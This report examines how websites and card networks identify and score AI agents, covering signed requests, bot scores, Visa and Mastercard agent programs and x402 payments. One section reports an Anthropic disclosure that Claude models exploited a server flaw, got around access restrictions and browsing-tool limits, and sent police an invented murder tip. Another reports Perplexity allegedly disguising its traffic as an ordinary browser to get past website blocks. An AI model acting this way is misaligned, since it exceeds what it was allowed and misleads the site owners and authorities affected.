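Publishers also gained procedural protections. According to Google's new help text, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026), Google will lift earlier penalties for European searchers, won't hold penalties imposed elsewhere against a page in Europe, and promises quicker and more detailed answers to reconsideration requests. Eligible sites can then go to mediation. The Digital Markets Act already required Google to offer a way to settle disputes like this, but publishers waited more than two years for one that covers this penalty.

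Google still has the spam policy and still notifies European sites of violations, but it no longer applies the penalties to searches from Europe. It still applies them to searches from everywhere else, so the same newspaper page can now rank higher in Germany than in the United States. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, overstated the change when he welcomed "the repeal of this policy" in Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*.

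Critics say the change will expose European searchers to more spam. ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) argues that Google gave way under threat of a huge fine and weakened a rule that protected users. ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, wrote within a week of the change and had no data on whether spam had increased. Separation may well prevent most of the added spam if Google detects the pages promptly.

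PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers' spam revenue while small sites burned* makes the fairer complaint that independent websites that lost traffic to Google's automated ranking changes met with Google's staff but got no remedy, while large publishers with lobbyists got an investigation. The manual penalty was also easier to challenge than an automated demotion, because publishers could show the Commission which rule Google had applied to them.

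### Does disclosure help abusers?

Scorers defend their secrecy by arguing that any reason they give an honest party also teaches dishonest ones how to get around the scoring. TechFreedom, which supported Google in the RNC case, adds that courts are not equipped to second-guess filtering that is probabilistic and constantly changing. Legislators have accepted much of this. The Platform-to-Business Regulation does not require companies to publish details that would let people manipulate search results, and American law bars a bank from telling customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity.

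But a scorer can explain a party's result, as the Austrian ruling requires, without publishing its formula. Google already does this when it names the rule a penalized site has broken. American lenders have for years told applicants the main factors behind their credit scores, and lenders still find the scores useful. In 2025 SCHUFA went further than the court required and announced a simplified score with 12 published criteria.

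Explaining a credit score is safer than explaining a spam score for two reasons. A borrower who learns that late payments hurt the score can improve it only by paying on time, which is what lenders want, while a spammer who learns that a phrase triggers the filter just changes the phrase. A spammer can also use the explanation under a new domain, but borrowers can't easily replace their identities. Explanations are therefore safest when the score measures conduct that is hard to fake and the party can't easily abandon its identity. For example, telling a party that users reported 0.5 percent of its messages as spam helps it evade detection much less than telling it that its mouse movements looked artificial.

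The time needed to review appeals is a better objection for website defenses. In the earlier illustration, a detector flagged 29,300 of a million requests. If a tenth of those led to appeals that took five minutes each, the website would need 244 hours, or about 30 working days, to review what might be a single day's traffic. Nobody can offer human review on that scale. Reviewing appeals about a lasting identity, such as an agent's signing key, is practical because one decision settles thousands of requests. Abusers would appeal too, but a scorer could ask applicants to identify themselves first, as Google does with political committees.

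### Who behind an agent has rights today

An AI agent has no rights of its own. American judges look for a person even when deciding liability. According to Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit ruled in the summer of 2026 that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Private websites also owe most visitors no access, so the people behind a refused agent need a specific right to rely on.

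**The user** for whom the agent shops or books has the most legal options, especially in Europe. A European user can ask both the shop and its scorer for any personal data they hold about them. If an automated score about that user leads to a refusal with serious consequences, such as the loss of a loan or a phone contract, the user can demand an explanation and usually a human review. A refusal to sell the user a pair of shoes probably isn't serious enough. The larger obstacle is that a website may score only the platform that signs the agent's requests, so there is no score about the user to inspect.

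In the United States, a user who is refused because of a credit or check-verification report has rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Companies that sell fraud scores generally maintain that their scores are not consumer reports. A firm that sold reports on the people behind agents, to help shops decide whether to accept their orders, would find that harder to argue, given the cases against Certegy and TeleCheck.

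**The operator** may be the same person as the user. Someone who runs an agent at home under a personal key could argue that the key's record is personal data, because it points to one person. A start-up running the same software for its customers can't make that argument for itself. A payment company that closes the start-up's account in Britain has to give it notice and a reason, and a marketplace that suspends it as a seller in the EU has to give it reasons and a complaints procedure. If the start-up's agent only visits a shop and is turned away, neither law applies. In an American court, the start-up would then be in much the same position as the RNC, complaining about a service that somebody else had ordered.

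**The developer** that builds the agent can rely mainly on contracts and competition law. The Digital Markets Act would help if Google or Apple kept the agent out of an app store on unfair terms. But the Commission has designated only seven companies under the act, not including Cloudflare, Visa or Mastercard. A developer shut out by one of those three would have to prove under general competition law that the company was dominant and had abused its position.

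A developer that competes with its scorer has a somewhat better case in America. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 does not protect a company that blocks a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons. The ruling removes a defense, but the developer would still have to prove its claim.

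## How websites identify and score AI agents

A website that recognizes an AI agent can set rules for it, such as letting it read pages but not submit forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, shows why site owners might want such rules. It describes four kinds of unintended behavior by Anthropic's Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

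One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. The tip was marked as spam, so the police did not pass it on for investigation. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

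If the request had carried a name the police could check, they could have called Anthropic the same day, but the name wouldn't have stopped the tip. A list of reputable companies wouldn't have stopped it either, since Anthropic would be on most such lists. To stop it, the police would have needed a rule about what any agent may do on that page.

### Why names and addresses are unreliable

Software that visits a website normally sends a line of text called the user agent, such as "MyBotCrawler/1.1". Anyone can copy another program's user agent, and agents that operate a Chrome browser often send Chrome's. In May 2025, Cloudflare gave this as one reason for proposing signed requests. A website can also compare the visitor's IP address with a list that the agent's operator publishes, but customers of cloud companies often share addresses, and the addresses change. An operator could agree on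 a secret password with each website, but this is impractical for an agent that might visit any site on the web.

### A signed request, step by step

Web Bot Auth replaces these methods with a cryptographic signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Suppose a company at agent.example runs an AI travel agent that tries to read a page on hotel.example.

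1. The company generates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and signs with it. Anyone who has the public key can check a signature but can't make one.
2. The company publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a standard location on agent.example.
3. For each request, the agent signs at least the name of the website it is visiting and the address of its directory. It also signs the time, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth.
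4. The agent sends its request with three extra headers. One gives the address of the directory, one lists what the agent signed, and one contains the signature.
5. The hotel's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that screens its visitors, fetches the directory unless it already has a recent copy. It then picks the key that matches the fingerprint.
6. It checks the signature with that key and makes sure the signature hasn't expired.

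If the check succeeds, the hotel knows that someone with a key published by agent.example signed the request. If the directory is unreachable and the hotel has no copy of the key, it can't check the signature. Meunier and Major advise treating such a request as neither verified nor forged.

The expiry time limits how long a thief can use copied headers. The minimum signature covers the hotel's name but not the page or the action. Someone who intercepts a request for room prices could therefore attach its headers to a booking request to the same hotel until the signature expires. The agent can close most of this gap by also signing the page address and the type of request, but Meunier and Major don't require it. They recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare's setup guide, *Web Bot Auth*, says a minute is often enough.

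A stolen private key is a bigger problem, because the protocol has no way to revoke it. The company can delete the matching public key from its directory, but a website that stores its copy for a day will keep accepting the thief's requests until it fetches the directory again.

### What a signature proves

Like a DKIM signature on email, a Web Bot Auth signature ties a request to an address but reveals nothing about conduct. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request. They also acknowledge that an agent can abandon its address and set up another. The protocol is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests" and is not designed to prevent this, so Friedman and Resnick's problem of easily replaced names remains.

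The signature doesn't identify the user either, and on a shared platform it may not identify the customer. Amazon's AgentCore Browser, a service that runs browsers for other companies' agents, signed every customer's requests with the same key during its preview. According to Cloudflare, Amazon plans to give each customer a separate key once the protocol matures. Websites could then block one bad customer without blocking the rest.

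Two parties can also sign the same request. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature. The website can tell that the browser forwarded a request Alice's agent had signed, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

Cloudflare is experimenting with a looser method for such chains, in which a platform adds a header naming the company whose agent it is carrying. A website's preference for or against that company then applies even when the agent arrives through another company's platform. The method works only for platforms that Cloudflare trusts, so an agent's treatment depends on Cloudflare's opinion of the platform as well as the website's opinion of the company.

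Most web requests are unsigned, and Meunier and Major write that a website can infer nothing about a visitor from a missing signature. Websites can still treat unsigned visitors worse, and critics expect this to make signing compulsory in practice.

### Bot scores and lists

Websites judge visitors' conduct mostly with tools from the companies that screen their traffic. To produce its bot score, Cloudflare compares each request with fingerprints of known automated software and gives a match the lowest score, 1. A machine-learning model scores most other requests. Cloudflare can also run code in the visitor's browser to detect browsers running without a visible window.

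Signing a request doesn't raise this score. Cloudflare's own remote browser, Browser Rendering, signs its requests and always gets a score of 1. A website that blocks low scores would block it, along with every other agent that accurately identifies itself, unless the owner makes an exception. Cloudflare's lists matter because owners can use them to make those exceptions.

Cloudflare lists verified bots, which mostly work for the company that runs them, as search engine crawlers do, separately from signed agents, which mostly take instructions from individual users. To be listed as a signed agent, an agent must come from a platform that signs its requests with Web Bot Auth and must comply with Cloudflare's policy. Only the policy covers how agents behave, and Cloudflare both writes it and decides who has broken it.

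The same technology can fall into either category. Browser Rendering can't be a verified bot because its customers decide where it goes. Cloudflare's URL Scanner, which uses Browser Rendering to inspect web pages, qualifies because Cloudflare directs all its requests and signs them with a separate key. Cloudflare's own services are therefore on lists for which it decides who qualifies.

An applicant that signs its requests must also register its key directory with Cloudflare. Cloudflare publishes both lists, along with the traffic it sees from each member, so outsiders can at least see which applicants it accepted. If a website owner sets no rules, Cloudflare applies its defaults, which on newer websites block AI crawlers and keep agents off pages with ads.

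Other companies sell similar scores on different scales.

| Score | Scale | Which end means "probably software" |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's bot score | 1 to 99 | Low |
| Akamai's bot score | 0 to 100 | High |
| Google's reCAPTCHA score | 0.0 to 1.0 | Low |

Akamai, which delivers and protects websites for many large companies, lets website owners divide its scoring scale into bands and respond differently to each. It also keeps its own directory of known bots, so passing Cloudflare's review doesn't automatically help an operator on a website that uses Akamai. Google suggests websites start with a reCAPTCHA threshold of 0.5 and adjust it after studying their own traffic.

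These scores were all designed mainly to separate people from software, so they are less useful to a shop that welcomes some software. Specialist vendors have therefore begun selling tools specifically for agents. In 2025, HUMAN Security launched AgenticTrust, which lets a website permit an agent to browse but not to log in or check out. The Philadelphia police needed a rule of this kind. These tools still have to detect that a visitor is an agent, and most of the evidence on how often they succeed comes from the vendors.

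### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare publicly punished Perplexity, an AI company whose search service answers questions by reading web pages. Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity was still getting their content after they had forbidden it in robots.txt, the file where a website publishes instructions for automated visitors, and blocked its declared crawlers.

To test whether Perplexity obeyed websites' bans on crawlers, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and banned all automated visitors from them. It then asked Perplexity about the domains and got detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare said that when a website blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity sent requests that looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, from IP addresses outside its published ranges. It counted 3 to 6 million of these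 disguised requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, it found that OpenAI's software read the instructions and stopped.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and gave its customers, including those on free plans, a rule that blocked the disguised traffic. A website that admitted all verified bots would therefore no longer automatically admit Perplexity, even if its owner didn't know about the dispute.

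Perplexity told TechCrunch that Cloudflare's post was a "sales pitch" and that the crawler it described wasn't Perplexity's. In a longer reply, it said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, a remote browser company, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, which would be about 1 percent of the disguised traffic Cloudflare had counted. It also argued that an assistant that fetches a page to answer a user's question is acting for that user, not crawling. Perplexity later made much the same argument when Amazon sued it over its shopping agent.

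Cloudflare tested Perplexity by asking it about particular websites. Perplexity defended fetching pages in response to such user requests, so the test can't show that it secretly collected pages on a large scale. But that defense doesn't explain why a request should pose as an ordinary browser after the website has refused it. If the disguised requests came from Perplexity or a service it had hired, removing Perplexity from Cloudflare's list of verified bots was a reasonable penalty.

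The number of disguised requests is harder to verify because Cloudflare identified them with machine learning and network signals that outsiders can't check. Signing wouldn't resolve this, because although a company can use a signature to prove that it sent a request, it can't prove that it didn't send an unsigned one.

Cloudflare investigated the complaint against Perplexity, decided the case and carried out the penalty, and there was no outside body to hear an appeal. Perplexity did learn the accusation and some of the evidence, which is more than Gmail usually tells a newsletter publisher, and it was prominent enough for the press to report its response. A small operator that Cloudflare removed might have trouble getting anyone to notice. About three weeks after penalizing Perplexity, Cloudflare named Browserbase among its first signed agents.

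### How many websites Cloudflare screens

In late 2025, about a fifth of all websites used Cloudflare, according to W3Techs, which surveys the technology behind websites. That was roughly four-fifths of the websites where W3Techs could identify an intermediary of this kind. Amazon's CloudFront, Fastly and Akamai each had about 1 or 2 percent of all websites.

Those figures overstate Cloudflare's lead in scoring bots, because they give a hobbyist's page the same weight as a bank's, and Akamai serves many large businesses. Many of the websites Cloudflare serves are on free plans, which don't let owners write rules based on individual bot scores. But Cloudflare can still change the default settings for these websites.

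Cloudflare had close to this share before it introduced Web Bot Auth or signed agents, so scoring agents did not produce it. Websites joined for faster pages and protection from attacks, often for free. That protection included bot detection, which probably attracted some of them. Like Visa and Mastercard, Cloudflare was already large for other reasons before it gained the power to judge a new kind of visitor.

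### What runs today and what is still a draft

| Item | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signing of agents' requests | In use at OpenAI, Amazon and others |
| The Web Bot Auth standard | Draft |
| Cloudflare's bot score and lists | In commercial use |
| Registries that anyone may curate | Draft, though Cloudflare publishes its own list in this format |
| A score from 0 to 1 issued by a "governance authority" | One person's draft |
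| Signing as evidence that an agent is trustworthy | Marketing |

Cloudflare's announcement of signed agents promotes Web Bot Auth as a basis for trust. In it, an engineer at Block, which makes the Goose agent, says the protocol "enables those sites to trust Goose", and the chief executive of Anchor Browser says it gives "trustworthy bots" reliable access. But Meunier, who helped design the protocol at Cloudflare, writes in the draft standard that a signature doesn't show whether an agent is benign. An agent's place on Cloudflare's list is some evidence of good conduct, but only because Cloudflare has reviewed the agent.

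The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) formed a working group on the standard in October 2025. Its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, set an April 2026 deadline for sending the technical specifications to the body that approves standards. The group missed that deadline and adopted Meunier and Major's draft as a working document only on September 1, 2026.

The charter rules out "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots", so the standard will cover identity and leave scoring to others. Email developed the same way, with an open standard for signatures and private scores at Gmail and Yahoo. The charter also directs the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". An earlier version, *DRAFT Charter*, more specifically warned against new "choke points" around the identity of non-browser software.

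Cloudflare's system and the draft have already diverged. Meunier and Major require agents to send the directory address in a new format. As of August 2026, Cloudflare's setup guide listed that format as a reason a signature would fail, so an operator that followed the September draft exactly would have failed Cloudflare's check. Cloudflare may have since adopted the new format, and mismatches are normal while a standard is changing. While they last, operators have to build for Cloudflare's version because so many websites depend on it.

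Cloudflare's proposed registry format is a plain text file that lists the addresses of agents' key directories. A website that imports the file fetches each key from the agent's own domain, so whoever curates the list can leave an agent out but can't replace its key with a false one. Operators can add a contact card with a name, a purpose and an expected request rate, but they write it themselves and it may go unchecked. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) is a later draft of the idea. Cloudflare publishes its list of trusted agents in this format, so websites that aren't its customers can use the list too. The open format could therefore make Cloudflare's list more widely used, or just as easily help other lists replace it.

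*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes a standard format for agents' trust scores. Chris Hood, who works at the company Nomotic, describes the draft as early, and no IETF group has adopted it. A "governance authority" gives each agent a score from 0 to 1 and signs it to prevent alteration. A score of 0 means no trust, 0.5 is neutral, and new agents should start between 0.40 and 0.60. Each score includes the time it was calculated, and Hood recommends that receivers accept scores up to 24 hours old for reading pages but only up to 30 seconds old for purchases.

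Hood keeps identity separate from conduct, so an agent that has proved its identity can still have a score of 0.30 because of its record. The score may combine several parts, including behavioral history and compliance with policy, but each authority chooses its own formula. In Hood's example, an agent has 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85 on four parts and 0.78 overall. The plain average would be 0.825, so a receiver can't work out the overall score from its parts. Hood recommends that authorities describe their methods publicly but doesn't require it.

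Hood models agent scoring on credit bureaus and invites Experian, Equifax and TransUnion to score agents. Receivers would choose which scoring authorities to trust, and several authorities could score the same agent. Credit scoring also allows both, yet those three bureaus still dominate it. Hood counts the bureaus' experience with disputes as an advantage, but the draft gives an agent's operator no way to dispute a score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act wouldn't help a company that runs agents, because it covers only individuals.

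The starting score would also give bad agents a reason to change identity. An agent whose score had fallen to 0.30 could register again and start again at about 0.50, unless the authority linked the new registration to the same owner.

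## How payment networks admit AI agents

Website defenses determine whether an agent may visit a shop. An agent paying by card must also meet the card networks' requirements. Mastercard advertises that "only registered agents can transact" through its Agent Pay program. Visa also approves agents and gives merchants a way to check for its approval.

### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

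Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) is a draft standard for recording what a shopper has allowed an agent to do. One of its examples is the instruction "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Mastercard developed the standard with Google, and Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay. With the two combined, the purchase would go like this:

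1. The agent operator registers the agent with Mastercard, once, before any shopping.
2. Mastercard issues a token, a substitute for the shopper's card number that works only for this agent. According to Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, the token has limits for each session and each merchant, and the shopper can cancel it without affecting other agents.
3. The shopper approves the instruction on a phone or computer, which signs it with a private key. The approval covers the shop, the $300 ceiling and the agent's own key, and it expires after a period of between 24 hours and 30 days.
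4. The agent visits the shop's website and signs its requests with Web Bot Auth. The company that delivers the website, such as Cloudflare, checks the signature on the shop's behalf.
5. The agent chooses a racket and balls for, say, $235. It signs a record of the payment for the network and a record of the basket for the shop. Both expire after about five minutes, and a shared code ties them together, so the agent can't show the shop one basket and pay for another.
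6. The agent enters the token as a one-time code that fits the shop's ordinary card fields.
7. The network checks the payment against the shopper's approval. The issuing bank then accepts or declines it and, if it accepts, pays the shop through the acquirer as usual.

| Check | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's signature | An unregistered bot posing as the agent | A registered agent that chooses badly |
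| Shopper's approval | An agent that nobody sent | An instruction the shopper worded badly |
| Spending limits | A $900 racket, or one from another shop | The wrong grip size |
| Token | Another program using the card details | A mistake by the right agent |

The software can't block a purchase over grip size because it can enforce only the limits on amount, payee and merchant. The draft treats brand, color and size as background information.

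The process is simpler if the shopper is present at checkout. The shopper approves the finished basket, and the agent only passes on that approval, which lasts about 15 minutes. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, describes a similar scheme in which an "open" mandate with a budget becomes a "closed" one for an exact amount and basket.

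Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its requests, and Visa's Agent Directory helps merchants recognize the agents Visa has verified. The shopper approves the payment with a passkey, a cryptographic login stored on the shopper's device. In *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, Visa tells merchants that a valid signature shows a request comes from a trustworthy source. A Web Bot Auth signature alone can't show that the source is trustworthy, so the assurance depends on how well Visa vets agents.

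### Who may register

A company with a single branded agent can join Visa's program directly and hold its own identifier. Smaller developers can join through an "Agent Enabler", an intermediary that holds the identifier and handles registration and certification for several of them, much as a small shop takes cards through Stripe.

To register a developer, the enabler gives Visa the developer's legal name, website, city, country and contact address. It also gives either a tax or company number, or details of the developer's relationship with an acquirer. As with MATCH, these details make it harder for a developer to escape a bad record by registering again.

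The operator then has to move through a test environment, a certification environment and live operation, and Visa must approve each step. Connecting to the test environment alone takes about ten business days. VentureBeat reports that agents are vetted for trust and reliability, but Visa's setup guide doesn't list the standards. It also lists no registration fee and describes no procedure for removing an agent. Visa checks an agent's signature whenever the agent requests payment credentials, so Visa could presumably cut off an agent at once.

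Mastercard's criteria are harder to find. In May 2026 its *Quick Start Guide* for Agent Pay was still an unfilled template, with "{Pet Store}" as the placeholder product name and only a note to the writer to outline the requirements under "Onboarding Requirements". Mastercard may have finished the page since. According to the template, Mastercard reviews each request for live access and notifies the applicant of its decision, but the template didn't mention an appeal.

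Mastercard's MATCH list of terminated merchants is harsh, but a listed merchant can at least learn the reason code and knows the entry lasts five years. Neither network's setup guide describes anything similar for agent operators that are removed.

### A shared framework and two pilots

An operator that wants its agent to work everywhere currently has to satisfy each network separately. In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, the global payments arm of China's Ant Group, began work on a common Know Your Agent framework. The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026) reports that networks, digital wallets and marketplaces could recognize trusted agents from one another's systems. Each company would keep its own approval process and risk controls. The companies are working through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by Singapore's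 central bank.

The framework could save developers a good deal of integration work, but it would not require Visa to accept an agent that Mastercard has approved, and an agent refused by both would gain nothing from it. UnionPay, which handles nearly as many purchases as Visa, is not among the three companies that announced it.

*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots in which businesses are testing similar checks. In one, agents pay approved invoices. Billtrust, which handles invoices for suppliers, uses Visa's protocol to authenticate the buyer's agent, and BILL, a payments software company, then completes the payment.

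The other pilot is between Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit, and Hyundai Card, a South Korean card issuer. Hyundai Card's agent managed euros in a Frankfurt account and could request currency trades to keep enough money there. Kinexys's agent checked who was asking and compared the request with a signed mandate from Hyundai Card. It could then make the trade, refuse it or send it to a person. The companies have finished the initial phase, which used one agent on each side.

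Both pilots involved companies that had already agreed to work together. They are useful tests of whether an agent can prove its identity and authority, but not of how well the checks work between strangers, which is where receivers need reputation scores.

### How many agents are paying

AI agents have made few live card payments so far, judging by the networks' announcements. In March 2026 Mastercard and the Spanish bank Santander completed what they called Europe's first live payment by an agent within a regulated banking framework. Mastercard also described an earlier purchase in New Zealand, in which an agent bought cinema tickets with a Westpac debit card and the issuing bank, the acquirer and the cinema could all see that an agent was paying.

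By July, Visa (2026) had agents buying from independent merchants with cards from more than 30 European issuers. It named 31 banks and payment companies and four of the merchants, including the travel site lastminute.com, but did not give the number or total value of purchases. The chief executive of lastminute.com called the work a pilot and said it was "early days".

Agents make more payments outside the card system. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports 13 million agent payments on the XRP Ledger, a blockchain associated with the company Ripple. The count is a poor guide to their value, because software often pays tiny amounts for data or computing. At a tenth of a cent each, 13 million payments would total $13,000.

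Forecasts are much larger. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) cites a McKinsey estimate that agents could orchestrate up to $5 trillion of consumer spending worldwide by 2030. "Orchestrate" may cover purchases where an agent finds the product and a person pays, so even an accurate forecast wouldn't mean that agents make $5 trillion in payments.

### Who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing

Cardholders can usually get their money back if a thief uses their card, but this is harder when their own agent makes the mistake. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* borrows an example from lawyers at Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, under budget and from an approved seller. The agent has broken no rule, but the ticket is useless because the one-hour connection is too short for the traveler to clear customs and recheck bags.

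Visa released its framework for payments by AI agents on April 18, 2026 (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, 2026). TinyFish, which makes agents, reports that the rules hold cardholders responsible for an agent's purchases as if they had made them themselves. A traveler whose agent buys a plane ticket would then have to pay for it, unless the airline had done something wrong.

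The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has committed to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. The value of this commitment depends on what counts as erroneous, but it gives American Express a reason to track which agents make mistakes and stop registering the worst ones. Visa has less reason to do this if its cardholders pay for their agents' bad choices.

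Mastercard's record of the shopper's instructions would help establish what the shopper asked for, but the draft does not cover dispute resolution. Suppose the record shows that the shopper asked for a size 42 shoe and the agent ordered a 44. A chargeback would take the money from the shop, which sent what the agent ordered. The agent or its operator is at fault, but ordinarily neither is part of the chargeback process. The shopper might have a claim against the operator if its terms of service allow one.

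The evidence available in disputes over agent purchases is also incomplete. TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed* notes that Visa's rules require instructions defined by the cardholder, and require order confirmations to be kept for 120 days. These records show what the shopper permitted and what the agent bought, but not how the agent interpreted the instructions or why it chose one flight over another.

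Delayed purchases are hard to classify under card rules, which distinguish payments started by the customer from payments started by the merchant. The rules expect the customer to take part in the first kind, and require the second kind, such as a subscription renewal, to refer back to an earlier payment by the customer. Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy a racket from any shop when the price falls, and the agent finds one two weeks later. The shopper is absent and has never dealt with the shop. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's analysis, concludes that no network rule has a dedicated category for this case. Visa's own consultants have called for new liability frameworks for payments made with no human present.

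American law may not protect the shopper either. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, generally treats a payment as authorized if the consumer gave the payer access to the account and had not yet told the bank to end that access. Lawmakers had people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a card. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services, reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked the federal consumer finance regulator in March 2026 to update the regulation so that people who use approved agents keep their right to have errors fixed.

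### Registration is not a score

A registered agent has passed a check on its operator and software before it starts buying. A reputation score would depend on what the agent did afterwards, such as how often shoppers disputed its purchases.

There is little evidence that the networks score agents yet. Eco, a stablecoin company that doesn't run Mastercard's fraud scoring, claims that the scoring uses the agent's identity and the shopper's consent as signals. Even if Eco is right, Mastercard would be scoring the payment, with the agent as one factor, rather than keeping a score for the agent. Lev Brodsky, the technology chief of the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly in November that building agent checks into fraud systems was still the industry's "next logical step".

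Until banks' fraud models take an agent's registration into account, they will sometimes refuse legitimate agents. Brodsky gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server, with none of the usual signs of a person using the website. This is normal for an agent but looks like fraud.

The networks have the data they would need to score agents. Each token is tied to one agent, and the network sees that agent's payments across many shops and banks. Combining those payments with disputes would give a dispute rate for each agent, like the one Visa already calculates for merchants. If the networks start scoring agents, they will begin with an advantage in the amount of data they hold, and operators will already depend on them for registration.

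Merchants may want a reputation score for agents even if the networks don't. Shoppers' disputes over their agents' purchases would presumably count toward the merchant's ratio under Visa's monitoring program. A shop near the program's limit would have good reason to refuse agents that cause many disputes, but it would need someone to identify them.

### x402, a way to pay without a card network

A card is a poor way to buy something that costs a tenth of a cent, because processors commonly charge a fixed fee of around 30 cents plus a percentage. In 2025, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced an alternative called x402, named after 402 "Payment Required", a code in the web's basic protocol that had gone almost unused since the 1990s.

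Suppose an agent wants a weather report from a website that charges for data. The website answers the agent's request with code 402, a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached. The website, or a service it uses called a facilitator, checks the payment and records it on a blockchain. The website then sends the report.

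The agent needs money but no card, registration or approval from Visa. The payer can't reverse the payment through a bank, so the website doesn't risk a chargeback and has less need to know the payer's record. The buyer bears the risk instead, because x402 itself has no dispute process if the weather report is wrong or never arrives. The agent would therefore want a reputation score for the seller.

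Coinbase and Cloudflare announced a foundation to maintain the standard in September 2025. Block, the payments company behind the Goose agent, joined a year later, according to PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026). A foundation that maintains a payment format doesn't decide who may pay. But the issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze an address, and a facilitator can decline to process a payment, though a website can switch facilitators more easily than a shop can do without Visa.

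A shop can block an agent even if the agent is able to pay. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse about two weeks after its launch, and the bank JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from customer accounts. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself as an agent while browsing. Meta replies that its users approve every transaction, but they do so inside Muse, where Amazon can't check. Daodu reports that the identity company Proof has introduced a protocol, x401, to fill this gap. It lets a website require evidence of who the agent represents, backed by a government ID and a biometric signature, before approving a transaction. A shop that used both x401 and the payment protocol x402 could do without the card network, but it would depend on an identity company instead, and the buyer would lose the anonymity that x402 allows.

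The card networks are also moving into this kind of payment. Visa has been working with Coinbase to make its agent protocol compatible with x402. In June 2026 Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines, with backers including Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe. In Mastercard's example, a coffee shop asks an agent to build its website and approves a budget. A program on a blockchain records the budget, and the agent pays for photographs, text and hosting with signed vouchers, which the sellers later exchange for ordinary money or stablecoins. Mastercard guarantees settlement, which x402 alone does not, but the service is for verified agents and relies on credentials the network issues.

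## Whether open registries or public identity can replace private scores

A website that doesn't want to depend on Cloudflare's lists, or a shop that doesn't want to depend on Visa's directory, could consult a public record of agents that anyone can read and add to, or ask for government-backed proof of who an agent works for. Developers have tried public records more than once, so there is some evidence of how they turn out. Government-backed identity for agents still exists mostly in laws and plans.

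### Telling strangers apart without an authority

An open record has to cope with one person posing as many. If no authority vouches for anyone, a computer can tell that two strangers are really two only by setting them a task that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a minute. Douceur proved that such tests fail in several ways:

- An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as 1,000 members.
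- If the tests don't all happen at once, a single machine can take one after another and collect as many names as it likes.
- If five existing members can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker with five accepted names can vouch for any number of fake ones.
- If the members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest machine can gain extra names. In a network of 100 honest members it could visit them five at a time under different names and end up with 20.

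The tests work only if everyone has nearly equal resources and runs them at the same moment, which Douceur considers unrealistic for a large network. He adds that some systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. A system that identifies machines by IP address, for instance, relies on ICANN, which oversees how addresses are allocated.

Douceur's proof concerns certainty. A registry might still work well enough if a fake name costs more than it earns.

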